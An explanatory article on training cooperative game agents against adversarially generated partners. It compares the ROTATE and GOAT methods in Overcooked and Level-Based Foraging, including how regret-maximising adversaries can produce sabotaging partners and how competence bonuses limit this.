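A fixed population contains only the difficulties its developers included. Developers can instead create new partners during training, each aimed at a weakness of the current agent. The worst case then covers every partner the algorithm can produce, so the choice of objective matters more. An adversary that minimises return creates partners that do not cooperate. One that maximises regret can create partners that cooperate with their own best response but sabotage the game with any other agent. Two recent methods, ROTATE and GOAT, restrict the adversary in different ways to prevent this.

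### Partners who refuse to cooperate

Suppose an adversary can create any partner for the two-partner game, including one who plays neither A nor B. Every policy earns zero with that partner, so training stalls as it did with partner Z. A fixed population has this problem only if a developer includes such a partner, but an adversary searching for the lowest return will find one whenever the game allows it. Most games do allow it. In a cooking game, for example, a partner can always stand still.

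Wang and colleagues tested this objective as a baseline for ROTATE, repeatedly creating partners that minimise the current agent's return and training the agent with them. In Level-Based Foraging, the resulting agent and its unfamiliar partners collected 19% of the food, compared with 89.5% for ROTATE. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone, the baseline agent scored 36 points and ROTATE's agent scored 107.

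The baseline did best in Asymmetric Advantages, scoring 259 points to ROTATE's 252. Each cook in this layout can reach everything needed to make soup alone, so an agent that trains with useless partners learns to do the whole job itself. This also helps it with better partners.

Regret excludes partners with whom nothing works, but a partner can be far less competent than others and still cause the most regret. Wang and colleagues show this with a one-step game, in which the partner chooses the column:

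| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 5 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | 5 | 0 |

If the agent plays A with probability p, its regret is 0 with a partner who plays X and 1 − p with one who plays Y. An adversary that maximises regret will choose Y, although Y gives every agent a lower return than X. The agent can still learn to play A from this partner, but it spends its practice time with someone who limits the pair to 1 point when 5 are available, which few real partners would do.

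### How a competent partner can sabotage the agent

Earlier methods for creating diverse partners, such as LIPO, BRDiv and CoMeDi, had a more serious problem. These methods train partners to score well with a designated teammate, often a copy of themselves, and badly with one another. This approach, called adversarial diversity, aims to make each partner learn a different convention.

A partner can also score badly with outsiders by recognising them and then ruining the game. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023) describes partners who deliberately play cards that do not fit. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that partners can recognise outsiders with a handshake, a set of moves only the intended teammate knows. CoMeDi tries to prevent this by also training partners to cooperate from positions that arise in games with a mix of teammates.

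The ten-round version of the two-partner game shows why an adversary would create such a partner. A new partner, G (for grudge), plays A in the first round, as E does, and a match gives a reward of 10. If the agent matches it, G keeps playing A. If not, G plays nothing for the other nine rounds.

Suppose the agent opens with B and then copies its partner's last move. It loses only the first round with E, so it earns 90 points and has a regret of 10. With G it earns nothing and has a regret of 100. The best response to either partner earns 100, so G is as competent as E when judged from the start of the game. An adversary that maximises regret will therefore choose G. After the first round, the agent can learn nothing from G, because no action earns any points.

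Wang and colleagues call it sabotage when a partner becomes incompetent in states it reaches with the agent, so that no policy could earn much from there. A partner who follows an unfamiliar convention also lowers the agent's return, but another policy could still do well from the same position. The agent can learn from that partner, so the researchers want the adversary to find such conventions.

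They define sabotage by the objective that produced the partner, because a harmless objective can produce the same behaviour. Their example is a robot chef in a corridor one cell wide. The robot cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if someone comes too close. Its designers may have trained it to put safety first, or an adversary may have found that stopping increases the agent's regret. The agent faces the same blocked kitchen either way, but only the robot trained for safety is likely to exist outside training.

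### ROTATE's training loop

Wang and colleagues first posted ROTATE in 2025 and have since revised it. The method alternates between creating a partner and improving the agent:

1. Keep the agent fixed. Train a new partner that gives the agent high regret, and train a best response to that partner alongside it.
2. Add the new partner to a buffer that contains all earlier ones.
3. Keep the partners fixed. Train the agent with partners drawn uniformly from the buffer.
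4. Return to step 1 with the improved agent.

The buffer stops the agent from forgetting old partners while it learns to work with new ones. Without it, the agent and the adversary could alternate between the same two conventions indefinitely. When Wang and colleagues removed the buffer, scores fell on every task except Asymmetric Advantages.

The ROTATE paper describes its method as minimax regret, but the agent maximises its average return over the buffer, and the worst case is used only to choose new partners. ROTATE samples partners uniformly from the buffer because worst-case sampling risks regret stagnation. The agent can still neglect a partner, but the adversary can then create another with the same convention, which gives that convention a larger share of the agent's practice.

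### The competence bonus

To keep partners competent, Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the adversary's objective. If J is the agent's return with a new partner and J* is the best response's return, the simpler version of the objective is

(J* − J) + λJ*,

where λ sets the size of the bonus. Theorem 1 states that any partner who maximises this expression satisfies

J* ≥ (λR_max + R_min) / (λ + 1).

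R_max is the highest return any partner can achieve with its best response, and R_min is the lowest return any partner can give the current agent.

Suppose R_max is 100, R_min is 0, and a developer wants every new partner to be able to reach at least 80 points. The bound is then 100λ / (λ + 1), so λ must be at least

(80 − 0) / (100 − 80) = 4.

Some partner has J* = 100. Its regret cannot be negative, so with λ = 4 its score is at least 400. The partner that the adversary chooses must score at least as much, so 5J* − J ≥ 400 for the chosen partner. Since J is at least 0, the chosen partner's J* is at least 80.

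The guarantee requires a much larger λ near the top of the scale: λ = 9 for a competence of 90, and λ = 99 for 99. At such high values, the bonus matters much more than regret, so the adversary gains little by finding the agent's weaknesses. A smaller λ may also produce competent partners, but without a guarantee. For example, if the agent tosses a coin in the one-step game, any λ above 1/8 makes the adversary choose X over Y.

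The theorem assumes that the adversary finds the partner with the highest possible score and knows its exact best response. Neither is certain with neural networks. Developers also rarely know R_max and R_min in advance, and Wang and colleagues used different weights for different tasks.

Even with an exact optimum, the bonus does not prevent sabotage. Partner E scores 10 + 100λ and partner G scores 100 + 100λ, so G scores 90 points higher for any λ. Their bonuses are equal because the bonus depends only on what a partner can achieve from the start with its best response, so G's behavior after a mistake does not affect it.

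### Measuring regret from every visited state

ROTATE's full objective therefore also measures regret and competence partway through the game. It uses states from two kinds of games: those the partner plays with its best response and those it plays with the agent. The adversary maximises the sum of four averages:

- the agent's regret from states in games with the best response
- the agent's regret from states in games with the agent
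- λ₁ times the best possible return from states in games with the agent
- λ₂ times the best possible return from states in games with the best response

The ten-round game has one state at the start of each round. If all ten states count equally, the two partners score as follows.

| | Partner E | Partner G |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's return | 90 | 0 |
| Best response's return | 100 | 100 |
| Score when measured only from the start | 10 + 100λ | 100 + 100λ |
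| Score when measured from every visited state | 2 + 55λ₁ + 55λ₂ | 20 + 10λ₁ + 55λ₂ |

After the agent's failed opening, nobody can earn anything with G, so the average best possible return in games with the agent is only 10 points, compared with 55 for E. The adversary now chooses E whenever λ₁ is above 0.4. Measuring regret from every state does not by itself make the adversary choose E, since G still scores higher when both weights are zero.

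Theorem 2 gives a similar guarantee for this objective. If the highest and lowest averages are again 100 and 0, an average competence of 80 requires λ₁ + λ₂ to be at least 8. This is an average over visited states, so a partner with whom 100 points are possible from 80% of those states, and none from the rest, would still satisfy it.

To measure competence in games with the agent, the algorithm must find out how well the best response would do from the same states. It can restart the game from a saved state, or let the agent play for a random number of steps and then replace it with the best response. Replacing the agent is harder when players rely on memory, because the agent can't interpret the best response's memory of the game so far. Wang and colleagues solved this in a version of Level-Based Foraging with limited vision by giving all players a shared estimate of the full state. ROTATE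 scored 0.89 with this estimate and 0.75 with ordinary memory, while CoMeDi scored 0.70.

A direct test of the objectives used a small five-round game. Each player chooses heads, tails or sabotage. Matching on heads or tails earns 1 point, and a mismatch earns nothing. If either player chooses sabotage, they lose 1 point and the game ends.

Partners who maximised regret only from the start were almost certain to sabotage in over a third of the 341 possible states, while ROTATE's partners almost never did. Adding the simple competence bonus reduced sabotage, but even at λ = 5 its probability averaged 21% across the states. With regret measured from every visited state, λ₁ = 3 alone brought this average to zero, while λ₂ = 5 alone left it at 8%. As in the ten-round game, the weight on competence in games with the agent, λ₁, was more effective.

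### ROTATE's results with unfamiliar partners

The main experiment used Level-Based Foraging and the five standard Overcooked layouts, with six training runs per method. All methods trained on the same total amount of play. Wang and colleagues then tested each agent with 9 to 13 competent partners per task. These partners were a mix of agents from ordinary joint training, agents from BRDiv, and hand-written programs.

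The table compares ROTATE with the best of six other methods on each measure. The worst-partner figures are percentages of the best known return with that partner.

| Task | ROTATE, average | Best other method, average | ROTATE, worst partner | Best other method, worst partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging (food collected) | 89.5% | 85.8% (CoMeDi) | 79% | 78% (CoMeDi) |
| Cramped Room | 175 | 145 (CoMeDi) | 34% | 28% (return-minimising) |
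| Asymmetric Advantages | 252 | 259 (return-minimising) | 56% | 64% (return-minimising) |
| Coordination Ring | 116 | 112 (CoMeDi) | 42% | 33% (PAIRED) |
| Forced Coordination | 107 | 104 (CoMeDi) | 47% | 43% (BRDiv) |
| Counter Circuit | 83 | 75 (PAIRED) | 39% | 38% (PAIRED) |

ROTATE had the highest average on five of the six tasks. It also had the highest worst-partner score on those five, but in Level-Based Foraging, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit its 95% confidence interval overlaps the runner-up's. Its main advantage is consistency, since no other method came close on every task.

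The agent still does badly with some partners. With its worst partner, it earned about a third of the best known return in Cramped Room and less than half on three other layouts. In Asymmetric Advantages, it probably fell behind with the hand-written specialists and the partners from BRDiv, some of which were rather adversarial. The return-minimising baseline was strong with both groups and weaker with more cooperative partners.

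Wang and colleagues also tested the agents with a model that imitates human players, but not with people. ROTATE earned between 61% and 87% of what two copies of the model earn together. ROTATE had the highest score only in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. The other methods were less consistent. CoMeDi, for example, scored 86% in Cramped Room but 43% in Asymmetric Advantages.

Several ablations, with three training runs each, show which parts of the method matter:

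- When the researchers measured regret only from the start and removed the bonus, scores fell on every task except Asymmetric Advantages. Adding the bonus back narrowed the gap on four of the six tasks. Measuring from every state therefore matters less on these tasks than in the small sabotage game.
- Large competence weights worked best in Level-Based Foraging, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and intermediate weights on the other three layouts. On those three, partners who were too easy to work with made worse training partners.
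- A new agent trained with the finished buffer did as well as ROTATE's own agent on three tasks and worse on the other three. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the partners themselves, and the order in which the agent meets them sometimes adds to it.

### GOAT and its model of plausible partners

Chaudhary and colleagues use a different restriction in GOAT (Generative Online Adversarial Training). Their adversary cannot train a partner freely. It can only choose one from a model that has learned to imitate cooperative players:

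1. Train a population of partners with MEP and record 100,000 games between its members.
2. Train a variational autoencoder on the recordings. This network compresses a player's behaviour into 16 numbers and learns to predict the player's actions from those numbers and the game so far.
3. Freeze the network. Each set of 16 numbers now defines a partner, and new sets can combine the habits of several recorded players.
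4. Train an adversary to choose sets of numbers that give the agent high regret, while the agent trains with the resulting partners.

GOAT estimates regret using the return a partner gets with a copy of itself in place of the return it would get with a best response. A penalty keeps the adversary's choices close to the range of numbers the network saw in training.

Since the adversary cannot change the network, it cannot teach a partner to sabotage. Chaudhary and colleagues also claim that the network cannot produce such behaviour at all, which is less certain. The adversary's objective still rewards a partner who plays well with its copy and badly with the agent. The network chooses actions based on the game so far, so it might choose poorly when the agent creates situations that are rare in the recordings. The adversary could then select partners who behave much like G, although nobody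 trained them to.

The network can also produce partners that are plausible but useless, so the adversary still needs a suitable objective. In one experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues kept the same network but replaced regret with raw return as the adversary's objective. The adversary then kept choosing from one group of low-scoring partners, such as one that stood still in a corner. With regret, it moved from one type of partner to another as the agent improved. The regret-trained agent also scored higher with a model of human play in the Overcooked layout Multi-Strategy Counter.

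### GOAT's results with people

GOAT's experiments cover a one-step matrix game and two Overcooked layouts, Counter Circuit and Multi-Strategy Counter. In the matrix game, several separate combinations of actions earn a reward. GOAT found all of them and gave more weight to the better ones, while self-play and MEP missed some. However, GOAT's network learned in this test from CoMeDi's partners, which had already found every combination, so GOAT contributed only the weighting.

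In the Overcooked study, 40 people recruited online each played six rounds with different agents. These were GOAT and five baselines: Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi, an agent trained with a model of human play, and GAMMA. Like GOAT, GAMMA trains with partners from a generative model of MEP's players, but it draws them at random, so comparing the two shows what GOAT's adversary adds.

In Multi-Strategy Counter, where players can make soup from onions or tomatoes, GOAT scored 38% higher than GAMMA, the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, it did better than three of the baselines but not significantly better than GAMMA or MEP. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three were close to the best possible score there. People rated GOAT as more adaptable on the harder layout, and about as frustrating as the other agents.

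The study probably overstates how certain its results are. For the comparison with CoMeDi in Multi-Strategy Counter, it reports a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is hardly possible with 40 people playing one round with each agent. The tests may have treated many measurements from the same round as independent. A 38% difference could still be real.

### Which realistic partners each method might exclude

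Nobody has yet compared ROTATE and GOAT directly. Both papers used Counter Circuit, but with different test partners and training budgets. The two restrictions also exclude different partners.

ROTATE's competence bonus discourages partners with whom no agent could score well, but does not limit how strange a competent partner may be. The adversary can produce a convention that no person would use, as long as some other policy can follow it. GOAT's network favours behaviour similar to the recordings, so it should produce fewer strange conventions, but it may also miss ordinary ones. If no MEP partner passes onions across the counter, GOAT's adversary is unlikely to find a partner who does. *PopGen*'s experiments showed that trained populations can lack whole roles, such as serving soup.

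A novice could lose out under both methods. Suppose the agent earns 20 points with a novice, while the best response earns 60, perhaps by doing most of the task itself. With a skilled stranger, the agent earns 90 of a possible 100 points. The table uses the simpler version of ROTATE's objective.

| | Novice | Skilled stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's return | 20 | 90 |
| Best response's return | 60 | 100 |
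| Partner's return with a copy of itself | 10 | 100 |
| True regret | 40 | 10 |
| ROTATE's score at λ = 4 | 280 | 410 |
| GOAT's estimate of regret | −10 | 10 |

The agent has four times as much to gain with the novice, but both adversaries would choose the skilled stranger. ROTATE would choose the novice only if λ were below 0.75, because the bonus penalises the novice's lower potential. GOAT underestimates the regret with the novice because two novices do badly together, and it would do so even if the recordings contained plenty of novices.

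How much this matters depends on the kitchen. In Asymmetric Advantages, a good cook can score highly beside a novice who stays out of the way, so the novice would count as fairly competent. In Forced Coordination, a slow partner limits the score however good the other cook is.

Both methods can also exclude partners who stop cooperating after a mistake. ROTATE's bonus discourages generating partners like the robot chef with a safety stop or a person who gives up after a collision, because nobody can earn much reward with either once they stop. GOAT would include them only if the recordings contained similar behaviour.

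A developer who expects such partners could add them to ROTATE's buffer by hand. Uniform sampling would then make the agent train with them regularly, though less often as the buffer grew. With GOAT, the developer would need to add recordings of them and replace the copy in the regret estimate with a trained best response.
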